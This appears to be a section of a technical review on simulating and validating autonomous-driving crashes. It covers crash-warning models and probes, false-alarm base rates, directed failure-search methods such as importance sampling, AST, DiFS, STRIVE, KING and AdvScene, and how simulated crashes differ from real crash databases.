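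The warning model, VLAAD, still had difficulty with the task. It learns from video clips paired with short descriptions. One version splits each clip into short segments and learns which ones contain the danger, even though the label covers the whole clip. In a CARLA town outside its training data, this version had an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.655 for the version that doesn't split clips. When the main video network was frozen before any training on CARLA images, the AUC was 0.522, little better than guessing.

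The paper also introduced Real-Collide, a set of 500 real dashcam clips of collisions and 500 of normal driving. VLAAD had an AUC of 0.766 on these clips, but the version tested was trained on real footage from two other datasets, so the result doesn't test whether CARLA-Collide prepares a model for real roads. The small GTACrash test on real videos is better evidence on that question.

The researchers then gave VLAAD's risk score to TransFuser++ as an extra input and retrained it briefly:

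| Version of TransFuser++ | Driving score | Collisions per km | Distance driven (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.44 | 1.65 | 97.9 |
| Retrained without a risk score | 4.38 | 1.73 | 97.1 |
| Retrained with the simpler risk score | 4.44 | 1.87 | 89.9 |
| Retrained with the risk score from divided clips | 5.07 | 1.61 | 104.3 |

The driving score rose by 14%, mostly because the car got further along its routes and received smaller penalties. Collisions per kilometre fell by only 2%, and the total number of collisions rose from about 161 to 168 because the car drove further. The simpler risk score made collisions more frequent, so a noisy warning can be worse than no warning.

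In October 2026, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, looked for warnings inside the driving network itself. Such a network computes a list of numbers for each nearby road user, for its own plan and for each piece of the map. Their probe turns each list into a risk score $\ell_n$ with a simple weighted sum, and combines the $N$ scores as

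$$g = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose nine elements score −3 and one, a car about to cut in, scores 3. With $\tau = 1$ the result is 0.72, which converts to a risk of 67%. A plain average would be −2.4, or 8%, because the nine harmless elements would drown out the dangerous one.

The probe learned from failures during the networks' own drives on Bench2Drive. Its task was to flag the two seconds before a collision, a red light or stop sign violation, or a departure from the route. The last two columns below use a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of the safe frames.

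| Driving network | AUC of the probe | Best AUC of the other monitors | Failures caught (%) | Average warning when caught (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 50 | 1.4 |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 73 | 1.6 |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71 | 1.7 |

The other monitors used the networks' outputs, checking, for example, whether plans kept changing. On DriveTransformer and VAD, one of them caught slightly more failures than the probe, but the probe had the longest average warning time, counting misses as zero.

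The network's own plan was the most useful source. A probe for DriveTransformer trained without it caught 31% of failures instead of 50%. Noise acts after the network has chosen its action, so the plan would show no sign of a disturbance until the car had begun to move off course. A probe trained on a network's own mistakes might therefore warn too late about crashes caused by noise, and the reverse could also be true.

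### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

An alarm's precision is the chance that it is correct. For a detector that catches a share $s$ of dangerous windows and raises false alarms in a share $f$ of safe ones,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,q}{s\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of windows that are dangerous. Suppose the detector catches 95% of dangerous windows and has a false alarm rate of 5%. If one window in 1,000 is dangerous, its precision is

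$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9%. With a new window every two seconds, an hour of driving has 1,800 windows. The detector would correctly flag one or two of them and raise about 90 false alarms.

| Share of windows that are dangerous | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 5 | 83% | 0.2 |
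| 1 in 100 | 16% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 526 |

The same detector looks excellent on a balanced test set like Real-Collide but useless on an ordinary commute. The second row corresponds to a set with four safe examples for each crash, the ratio suggested earlier for matching. AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common danger is.

Published detectors fall well short of a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. VLAAD's accuracy and F1 score on Real-Collide imply that it detected about 65% of the collisions and raised false alarms on about 20% of the normal clips. If one clip in 1,000 showed a collision, about 0.3% of VLAAD's alarms would be correct.

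The benchmark routes used for the probe are also far more dangerous than ordinary roads. Another monitor did no better than chance on DriveTransformer, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.08. That area roughly equals the share of dangerous frames when a monitor is guessing, so about 8% of the frames were dangerous. The probe flagged 30% of the dangerous frames at a false alarm rate of 5%, which gives a precision of 34%. If only one frame in 1,000 were dangerous, the same rates would give a precision of 0.6%.

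Even a rate of one dangerous window in 1,000 is far too high if only crashes count as danger. A two-second window at 25 m/s covers 50 m. With one crash involvement per 484,000 km, about one window in 10 million would end in a crash, and the detector in the table would raise roughly 500,000 false alarms for each crash it caught. To be usable, a warning model needs a much lower false alarm rate, and its alarms for near misses have to count as correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when one window in 1,000 is dangerous, it can raise a false alarm in only about one safe window in 1,050.

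If false alarms were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% and raise precision to about 27%. But whatever confuses the model, such as a lorry close alongside, is often still there two seconds later. The builder can measure the real effect by running the model on a long set of ordinary, unmatched drives and counting false alarms per hour.

### How far the results carry over

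The evidence that the probes generalize is strongest for **new routes**. Liang and colleagues tested the same probes, with the same alarm thresholds, on two new sets of CARLA routes. On 220 new short routes, the probes caught 69% to 72% of failures, with false alarms in 2.7% to 6.4% of safe frames. On 20 routes from CARLA's benchmark, they caught 50% to 68% of failures, with false alarms in 2.8% to 5.6% of safe frames.

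Driving policies may transfer to new settings less well than warning models do. When PlanT 2.0 was trained without data from the town containing its long test routes, its score on those routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Part of that drop may come from less varied training data, because the town had supplied almost 40% of the original samples.

None of these studies tested a model on types of noise that were absent from its training data. ReSim's random manoeuvres come from one fixed list, and DSRL has only one kind of disturbed driver. Leaving some types of noise out of training, as suggested earlier, would make such a test possible.

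There is little evidence on whether these models work with **new policies**. Each of the three driving networks had its own probe, trained on that network's failures, so the good results don't show that a probe would work on another network. CARLA-Collide's crashes came from TransFuser++, and the driver that the risk score was meant to improve was also based on TransFuser++. A warning model that uses only positions and speeds would be easier to move between drivers than one that uses a particular network's internal activations, but it would still need to be tested on crashes from a different expert.

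These studies don't directly support claims about new simulators either. The DSRL policies were trained and tested in MetaDrive, and the probes and PlanT 2.0 were run only in CARLA. The earlier comparison of vehicle physics gives some reason for caution.

ReSim gives the strongest evidence that simulated data helps on **real roads**, because adding CARLA clips to its training data improved its predictions on real video from a dataset it wasn't trained on. This supports adding simulated driving to a much larger amount of real footage, but not training on simulated crashes alone. The planner test also used real scenes, but NAVSIM scores a short plan against traffic that doesn't react, and nobody drove the chosen plans on a road.

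## Replacing random noise with a directed search

Random noise is hard to improve on when crashes are common. In the most dangerous cell of the invented experiment, 18% of episodes end in a crash. If a one-minute episode takes two seconds to simulate, the simulator produces a crash every 11 seconds on average. If only one in 5,000 episodes ends in a crash, producing one takes almost three hours, and at one in two million it takes over six weeks.

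Crashes are very rare when several events have to coincide. Suppose a collision happens only if the car ahead brakes, the gap in the next lane closes and the steering error peaks at the same moment. If each does so in one episode in 50, independently of the others, all three coincide in one episode in 125,000. Crashes are also rare when the driving system under test is very good. In both cases, choosing the disturbances can be more efficient than waiting for random noise to produce the right ones.

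### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws larger disturbances than a reference model would, then corrects for the difference. The reference model, $p$, describes how often each disturbance occurs in reality. In the simplest case, each episode has one steering error that lasts a second, with a standard deviation of 0.01 rad. If the car crashes whenever the error exceeds 0.04 rad to the left, the true crash rate is 3.2 per 100,000 episodes.

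1. Choose a wider distribution, $q$, here with a σ of 0.02 rad.
2. Draw the errors from $q$ and run the episodes. About 2.3% of them crash.
3. Give each episode $i$ the weight $w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is its error.
4. Add up the weights of the crashes and divide by the number of episodes, $N$:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{episode } i \text{ crashes}\}$$

A crash with an error of 0.04 rad gets a weight of 0.005, and one with an error of 0.05 rad gets 0.00017. Running 10,000 episodes produces about 228 crashes, and the estimated crash rate has a margin of error of about 19%. Sampling from the reference model would take 3.5 million episodes to reach the same precision.

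This works less well when an episode contains many errors, because its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. A few episodes then have enormous weights and dominate the average. The effective sample size is the number of unweighted episodes that would give about the same precision. For $T$ independent Gaussian errors, multiplying the noise scale by $k$ leaves a share of

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{2k^2-1}}{k^2}\right)^{T}$$

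of the original sample.

| Noise scale, relative to the reference | 10 errors | 100 errors | 600 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 96% | 65% | 7% |
| 1.1 | 86% | 22% | 0.01% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 0.7% | Almost nothing |
| 2 | 1.6% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

With 100 errors and twice the noise, a typical episode has a weight of about $10^{-35}$, although the weights must average 1. Nearly all of that average comes from episodes with unusually small errors, which the wider distribution practically never produces. The estimated crash rate will usually be far too low, and its calculated margin of error will be too small to reveal this.

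Holding an error constant for several steps leaves only three things random: its size, start and duration. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise doesn't help, because it still needs a new random draw at every step. Enlarging the noise only around a dangerous moment also helps. In a 600-step episode, raising the noise scale by 20% for ten steps leaves an effective sample size of 61% of the original, while raising it for the whole episode leaves almost nothing.

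### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely disturbances that end in failure. An early application, in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), was to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of them. Its reward was

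$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on a collision} \\ -10000 - 1000\,d & \text{if the episode ends without one} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how unusual the disturbance is, roughly in standard deviations. Over 50 steps, the total penalty is 35 points for disturbances with $M = 1$ and 69 for those with $M = 3$. The penalty for failing to cause a collision is at least 10,000 points, so the search first learns to cause one and then looks for a likelier way to cause it.

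The same reward can guide the search over steering noise. With Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, $M$ should be computed from the new random draw at each step; otherwise, the search is penalized repeatedly for one persistent error.

Koren and colleagues tested an IDM driver modified to stop for pedestrians, but only for those already in the road. AST exploited this flaw by sending pedestrians quickly off the kerb.

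The most likely collision can be uninformative. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that AST tended to repeat similar failures, many of them unavoidable. In one test, the usual failure was a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped. Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken a set of safe-driving rules. In most of the collisions they then found, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the episode. They also gave extra reward for collisions unlike the earlier ones.

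### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) aims for the whole range of likely failures. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic samples by removing noise in small steps. The samples here are whole sequences of disturbances. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train it as follows:

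1. Run episodes with disturbances from the reference model and record how close each came to failure, for example the smallest distance to another vehicle.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce disturbances that lead to a requested distance.
3. Request distances between the current threshold and an actual collision, then simulate the results.
4. Lower the threshold to include only the most dangerous 30% to 50% of the new episodes, and retrain on the episodes that qualified under the previous threshold.
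5. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

For comparison, Delecki and colleagues also ran plain random sampling on each test problem until it had produced 1,000 failures. In a simulated F-16 with an automatic system to avoid hitting the ground, about one random episode in 9,000 failed, or one every six minutes on a single processor core. DiFS took 7.6 hours to train, and 69% of its samples then failed. Random sampling would have found about 74 failures in those 7.6 hours, so it would be the better choice for anyone who needed only a few dozen.

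In a simulated lunar lander, random sampling produced one failure per 1.8 million episodes, or one every 11 hours. DiFS finished training in 7.2 hours, and 67% of its samples failed. These times are only roughly comparable, because DiFS also used a graphics processor.

On the lander, 91% of AST's samples failed, but they were nearly all alike. Only 3% of the 1,000 true failures were close to an AST failure, compared with 88% for DiFS. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous episodes, found no lander failures.

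### A test on a commercial truck

Most tests of these methods used simple driving programs. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues tried both AST and DiFS on a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, supported the work and employs three of the researchers.

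In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway. The disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors are Gaussian and grow with distance. Their standard deviation is 2 m lengthwise when the vehicle is 50 m ahead, and about 0.2 m sideways when it is 4 m to the side.

| Method | Stage | Episodes | Collisions | Computing time | Cloud cost per collision |
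|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Evaluation | 2,000 | 0 | 26 h 14 min | No collisions |
| AST | Training | 1,000 | 877 | 8 h 56 min | $0.012 |
| AST | Evaluation | 300 | 284 | 5 h 32 min | $0.023 |
| DiFS | Training | 1,000 | 24 | 12 h 57 min | $0.648 |
| DiFS | Evaluation | 300 | 9 | 3 h 53 min | $0.518 |

After training, about 95% of AST episodes and 3% of DiFS episodes ended in a collision. The evaluation costs exclude training. With training included, each collision found during evaluation cost about $0.06 for AST and $2.25 for DiFS.

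AST also needed tuning first. With a learning rate of 0.0003, 96% of the episodes in a trial run ended in collisions, but with 0.001 or 0.00005, only 3% did.

The noise in DiFS's collisions was much more likely under the noise model than the noise in AST's. DiFS's collisions were also slightly less severe, with a typical relative speed of about 11 m/s instead of 13 m/s. Besides its nine collisions, DiFS produced ten near misses with a TTC below 1.5 s.

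Warner and colleagues class four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because at some point the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s². But the required deceleration passed that limit an average of only 0.23 s before contact, so earlier braking might still have prevented these collisions. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, although it was acting on false positions.

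To look for common causes, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a dataset, to 300 AST collisions. The noise fell into three groups. Sideways errors followed much the same pattern each time, while lengthwise errors varied more and affected the outcome more. The errors just before contact mattered most. Replaying each group's average noise pattern caused collisions again in every scenario they tried.

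The trained AST policy also caused a collision in all 200 episodes where the cut-in distance was 5 m longer or shorter. This analysis didn't include DiFS, so the claim that DiFS finds more diverse failures in this truck rests on only nine collisions and the earlier robot tests.

The study treats its noise model as an upper limit, on the grounds that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. That doesn't follow if real errors persist from one step to the next. The model draws a new error at every step, so the chance of 50 errors in a row all being more than one standard deviation to the left is about $10^{-40}$. A misaligned sensor could be off by that much at every step. The model may therefore assign almost no probability to some ordinary sensor faults.

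Random sampling used only the reference noise and produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which suggests a true rate below about 0.15% at that noise level. Warner and colleagues didn't try larger or more persistent random errors, which would have been a fairer test of the method described in earlier sections. When an IDM driver replaced the commercial planner, random sampling caused collisions in 40.1% of episodes, so a directed search may be unnecessary when the expert is an IDM driver.

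### Changing the other vehicles

A search can also change the other vehicles instead of the expert's controls. A crash is then better evidence of a weakness in the expert's driving, but the traffic may have to behave strangely to cause one.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al., 2021) introduces STRIVE, which adjusts the paths of all the vehicles in a recorded scene to cause a crash. A network trained on real traffic penalises unlikely movements, though less heavily for the vehicle closest to colliding. A second search then looks for a path that would have avoided the crash.

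STRIVE raised a rule-based planner's collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4% of scenes, and 86.8% of the crashes were avoidable. Each ten-vehicle scene took six to seven minutes of computing, which works out to about 27 minutes per avoidable crash. Tuning the planner on both these scenes and ordinary ones reduced its collision rate in held-out difficult scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%.

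*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) calculates how each small change to another vehicle's steering or speed would affect its distance from the ego vehicle. It makes the changes that bring them closer, then simulates the scene again. Within three minutes of computing per scene, it caused collisions in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 66.7% for random search over the same vehicles' movements. The two methods took similar times to cause collisions in half of the scenes (7.8 s for KING and 9.7 s for random search), so KING's advantage was mostly in the harder scenes. A rule-based expert found no safe way through about 20% of the scenes.

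Retraining a driving network on the solvable crashes, mixed with ordinary driving, reduced its collision rate at a separate set of busy junctions from 17.5% to 8.1% of routes. Retraining on ordinary driving alone gave a collision rate of 19.5%, so the improvement came from the crash scenes and not just from extra training.

### Searching for a dangerous starting scene

STRIVE and KING begin with an existing scene, which may offer few opportunities for a crash. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* that the ego vehicle never moves in 20% of the recordings in Waymo's motion dataset, and that in 30% no other road user is within 10 m of it at the start.

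The AdvScene method, published in September 2026, generates a new scene and adds one vehicle with a starting position and a destination. Reinforcement learning adjusts only this starting position and destination, using the outcomes of simulated drives. All the vehicles then drive normally.

The results below are averages over 12 combinations of ego driver and traffic driver, and each episode has about nine seconds of driving. A collision counts as the ego vehicle's fault if its front edge makes contact while the vehicle is moving faster than 0.5 m/s.

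| Starting scenes | Any collision (%) | Ego vehicle at fault (%) | TTC below 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1.34 | 0.15 | 1.26 |
| Extra vehicle placed close by a fixed rule | 9.07 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Generated, with a distant destination for the ego vehicle | 2.46 | 0.38 | 3.62 |
| AdvScene | 4.20 | 0.97 | 5.64 |

Placing a vehicle close by caused the most collisions, but the ego vehicle was at fault in only a tenth of them. Giving the ego vehicle a destination more than doubled the rate of at-fault collisions, and anyone using random noise can easily do the same.

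The averages don't show the large differences between traffic drivers. In the recorded scenes, an IDM ego vehicle was in a collision in 0.3% of episodes with IDM traffic and 3.8% with aggressive learned traffic.

By these averages, it takes about 670 recorded scenes to get one at-fault collision, compared with about 100 scenes from AdvScene, not counting its training. For one pair of drivers, generating eight ordinary scenes and keeping the most dangerous worked about as well as AdvScene. AdvScene also has to be retrained for each new driving policy, because it mostly learns the weaknesses of the policy it was trained against.

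### Dense reinforcement learning

A search program has trouble learning from long drives in which few steps affect whether there is a crash. If each episode has 600 steps, and one episode in 100 contains a dangerous moment lasting ten steps, then only one step in 6,000 affects the outcome, and random variation in the other steps obscures its effect.

Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful steps from the training data and joins the critical ones together. Critical steps are moments that demand action, and Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle testing centre, gives the example of another driver running a red light. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used the method to train background vehicles to test self-driving cars.

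Changing the background vehicles' behavior only at critical moments also keeps importance weights usable. If the vehicles depart from normal driving for only a few steps, only those steps change an episode's weight, as in the earlier example where noise increased for ten steps out of 600. The test can then estimate the crash rate in normal traffic without bias. Feng and colleagues report that this method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as testing in ordinary simulated traffic. They also tested a real car on closed tracks, with virtual vehicles around it.

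The estimate is still only as good as the model of normal driving, which they built from recorded traffic.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost per crash | Variety | Plausibility | Depends on the tested policy | Can estimate a crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Low unless crashes are very rare | High | Depends on the noise | No | For its own settings |
| Importance sampling | Lower for rare crashes | Depends on the wider distribution | Weights show how likely each crash is | Only if tuned to it | Yes, with few random draws |
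| AST | Very low after training | Low | Favours likely noise | Yes | No |
| DiFS | Moderate | High in robot tests | Close to the noise model | Yes | Not by itself |
| STRIVE, KING | Seconds to minutes | Several crash types | Other drivers may act oddly | Yes | No |
| AdvScene | About 100 scenes per at-fault crash | Includes dangers that start far away | Normal driving from generated starts | Strongly | No |
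| Dense reinforcement learning | Low after training | Limited by the traffic model | Based on recorded driving | Partly | Yes |

AST can't give a reliable crash rate even with importance weights, because the weights can't account for kinds of crash that AST never produces. A dataset made only with AST would also be too uniform to train a warning model.

Random noise needs no training and no tuning beyond the noise itself. Its episodes can run in parallel because none depends on the results of another. It produces safe episodes as well as crashes, and the same runs can test any number of experts. Any directed search should be compared with random noise using the same total amount of computing, including the computing used to train the search.

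If random noise finds near misses but few crashes, restarting from the near misses is a next step that takes little computation. Suppose one episode in 100 reaches a near miss, and one near miss in 100 turns into a crash. Finding a crash directly takes about 10,000 episodes. Saving the simulator's state at each near miss and continuing from it 100 times with fresh noise reduces this to about 100 episodes and 100 short continuations. Multiplying the share of episodes that reach a near miss by the share of continuations that crash still gives the crash rate, provided the restarts cover many different near misses.

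If even near misses are scarce, DiFS is the natural choice for building a varied dataset, and AST for quickly checking that a failure exists. The random episodes can still serve as the batch DiFS needs for its first round of training.

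## How simulated crashes differ from real ones

Even if every crash in a simulated dataset is believable, the dataset can still have the wrong mix, with too many sideswipes or too few serious impacts. Checking the mix requires comparing it with a set of real crashes, and every such set leaves some crashes out.

### What real crash data leave out

| Source | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
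| Police reports | Millions of crashes, with place, time and a short description | Many minor crashes; how each vehicle moved beforehand |
| CISS, in-depth American investigations | Inspections of vehicles and sites, often with data from the car's own recorder | Crashes after which no car or light truck needed towing |
| GIDAS, in-depth German investigations | Over 2,500 details per crash, many with reconstructed paths | Crashes without injury; most of Germany |
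| SHRP 2, instrumented cars | Video and sensor records from over 3,300 cars | Nearly all severe crashes, because few happened |
| Automated-vehicle incident reports | Crashes of automated vehicles, including very minor ones | Distance driven without a crash; usually the exact movements |

*Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024) combined data from CISS, GIDAS and SHRP 2 because none was enough alone. GIDAS supplied 861 rear-end crashes, but investigators reconstructed them from physical evidence and witnesses, so nobody knows in detail what the drivers did. SHRP 2 filmed its drivers but supplied only 37 rear-end crashes with data on the movements of both cars.

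GIDAS covers injury crashes around Hannover and Dresden, according to *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025). *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) used GIDAS to estimate the chance of a severe or fatal injury and found it was over 20% at an impact speed of only 20 km/h. The paper warns that this estimate may be slightly too high because GIDAS leaves out crashes at that speed in which nobody is hurt.

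Estimates of how many minor crashes are missing depend on the database. Li, Cao and colleagues report that police records miss 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes. Morando (2025), in *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, estimated that CISS misses about 77% of the cars in rear-end crashes without injuries. The estimate uses delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. It assumes that crashes become steadily rarer as delta-v rises, and that the chance of a crash entering the database follows an S-shaped curve. With delta-v in km/h, the fitted curve is

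$$P(\text{recorded}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta v - 12.2)/1.3}}$$

A car with a delta-v of 5 km/h has a 0.4% chance of appearing in the CISS data, while one with a delta-v of 20 km/h is almost certain to appear. The fitted values imply an average delta-v of about 8 km/h for all these cars and 20 km/h for the recorded ones. A simulator that accurately reproduced every real crash, however minor, would therefore seem to produce crashes that are far too mild compared with those in CISS.

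The 77% depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and Morando asks readers to treat it with caution. It also applies to CISS, not to police reports. The estimate implies about 5 million such cars in 2022. Police recorded 2.2 million, so police reports would have missed about 56%.

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States report crashes to NHTSA. The reports don't include how far the vehicles drove, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage from another source.

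Simulated crashes should not always resemble human ones. An automated driver doesn't fall asleep or look at a phone, but it may misjudge an object or brake for no reason. Background vehicles that represent human drivers should make human-like mistakes. The ego vehicle's crashes should resemble those of the system it represents, though that system may have had too few real crashes to compare against. Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2023) also discuss why past crashes may not represent future ones in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*.

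### Crash rates

Real crash rates vary with the place and the definition of a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. City traffic explains part of this 32-fold difference, and a lower threshold for counting a crash probably explains much of the rest. The paper's simulated drivers crash about once every 10 km.

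Simulated traffic can also be far too safe. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recorded traffic to predict each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 s ahead, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. Their simulator drew every vehicle's acceleration at random around the prediction. With Gaussian draws based on German motorway traffic, there were no crashes in 35.3 million miles. A rate of about 2 crashes per million miles would have produced about 70.

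They replaced the Gaussian with a distribution in which large deviations are much more common:

$$P(|\text{deviation}| > s) = \left(1 + \frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here $s$ is measured in predicted standard deviations, and $a$ and $k$ are fitted to the data, with $k$ negative. The simulated rate became 3.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.3 for automated vehicles, whose real rate ranges from 0.6 to 1.0.

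The Gaussian may have failed partly because it was too narrow, as well as because of its shape. For Waymo's data, $a$ is 4.11 and $k$ is −0.23, so about 3% of accelerations are more than five predicted standard deviations from the prediction. The formula also implies that the true standard deviation is about 2.1 times the predicted one. A Gaussian with that larger standard deviation would put 1.6% of accelerations beyond the same point, about half as many. The shape matters much more further out. Beyond ten predicted standard deviations, the fitted formula gives 0.5%, while the wider Gaussian gives about one in 700,000.

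The agreement with real crash rates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues report no significant difference between the simulated rate of 3.1 crashes per million miles and the real rate of 2, with a test statistic of 0.88. About four simulated crashes in 1.3 million miles would give that result. If the count was that small, the true simulated rate could be from about 1 to 8 per million miles.

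Real drivers mostly drive normally until they make one large mistake, and Gaussian action noise does not reproduce this pattern well. Noise matched to ordinary driving will cause almost no crashes, and raising its standard deviation σ until crashes appear makes the car wander all the time.

### Crash types and roads

In Chen and colleagues' motorway simulation, about 80% of the crashes were rear-end collisions and 20% involved cutting in. Few other types were possible because the simulated motorway had no junctions or pedestrians. Adding steering noise to IDM traffic tends to produce the opposite bias, with too many sideswipes and too few rear-end collisions.

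The simulated road can also exclude crashes. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 100 randomly chosen American crash reports in CARLA:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Road had vertical features the software couldn't handle | 17 |
| Report was incomplete | 10 |
| Location was inconsistent | 8 |
| Map worked, but the simulation produced no collision | 13 |
| Crash reproduced | 52 |

Without the first group, the sample is less representative, because it can't include a crash that depends on a hill hiding the car ahead. Of the 52 reproduced crashes, 23 were head-on and 19 were angle collisions, in which one vehicle typically hits the side of another. None happened at a roundabout. This mix is very different from that in Chen and colleagues' simulation, so a builder has to choose real crashes from the same kind of road before comparing crash types.

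Some crashes require another road user to break a rule. CARLA's driving benchmark scripts several of these from NHTSA's list of common pre-crash situations, including a car running a red light and an oncoming car crossing into the ego vehicle's lane. It also scripts a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Noise on the ego vehicle's controls can't make any of these happen if the background traffic always obeys the rules.

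### Impact speed and severity

Bärgman and colleagues generated rear-end crashes with a model of driver behaviour and compared them with 103 real ones from GIDAS:

| Crashes | Average delta-v (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Real GIDAS crashes | 17.84 |
| Generated, all | 13.63 |
| Generated, after matching GIDAS's selection of crashes | 17.50 |
| Generated with a simpler driver model | 22.55 |

The generated crashes at first seemed 24% too mild on average. Most of that gap arose because GIDAS leaves out harmless crashes, and after correcting for this, the difference was 2%. Adjusting the driver model to close the original gap would have made the model worse. The distributions could still differ, because a mix of very gentle and very violent crashes can have the same average as a set of moderate ones.

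Crashes in dense simulated traffic may be too mild to appear in real databases. In a rear-end crash between two cars of equal weight at a closing speed of 3 m/s (10.8 km/h), each car's speed changes by about 5 to 7 km/h, depending on how much they bounce apart. By Morando's curve, such a crash has at most a 2% chance of entering CISS.

Wu, Flannagan and colleagues warn that simulations based on ordinary driving typically produce few severe crashes. A safety system tested in these simulations would get credit mainly for preventing minor damage.

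### The last five seconds

Wu, Flannagan and colleagues also weighted their real rear-end crashes to represent the full range of severity in the United States, then sorted them by what the cars were doing five seconds before impact:

| Five seconds before impact | Share of crashes (%) |
|---|---|
| Following car faster than a moving leader, brakes before impact | 30.9 |
| Following car faster than a moving leader, never brakes | 9.6 |
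| Following car approaching a stationary leader | 13.1 |
| Both cars stationary | 16.3 |
| Both moving, following car no faster, brakes before impact | 17.5 |
| Both moving, following car no faster, never brakes | 12.6 |

In at least 22% of these crashes, the following driver never braked. An IDM driver would have braked in nearly all of them, as would a competent expert with only mild noise added to its pedal inputs.

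The crashes that began with both cars stationary are even harder to reproduce. In more than half of them, the following driver accelerated abnormally, for example by moving off before the car ahead had left enough room. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues controlled the following car with a modified IDM that kept it stationary until the gap was large enough. Their simulated crashes therefore contained too few small starting gaps. The largest difference between the simulated and real cumulative distributions of this gap was 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1.

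### Where the differences come from

Bärgman and colleagues model human drivers who crash because of long glances away from the road, short following distances, weak braking and sleepiness. Adding noise to an expert driver's actions imitates none of these well, because the expert still sees everything and keeps correcting for the noise.

Suppose two cars are moving at 25 m/s, 25 m apart, and the leader brakes at 6 m/s². If the following driver looks away for the first two seconds, the gap shrinks by 12 m. The driver would then have to brake at more than 11 m/s² to avoid a crash, which ordinary tyres don't allow. The pedal error of 0.5 m/s² described earlier would change the car's position by only 1 m in that time. Noise also can't reproduce a wrong expectation, such as a driver's belief that an oncoming car will wait.

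Researchers can study these reactions by putting people in a driving simulator. Senthil Kumar, Thalapanane and colleagues (2025), in *DISC*, recorded the braking, steering and gaze of 110 people in twelve virtual-reality scenarios, including a jaywalking pedestrian and a car running a red light. Some drives took place in fog, rain or snow. The participants knew that no crash could hurt them, so they may have driven less carefully than on a real road.

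**Background drivers.** Besides stopping too reliably, rule-based cars can drive too much alike. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) compares a rule-based model with a learned one at real junctions. Both models reproduced the real traffic volumes well, but the rule-based cars followed nearly identical paths and the learned ones varied much more. So matching traffic volumes doesn't show that a simulator produces realistic conflicts.

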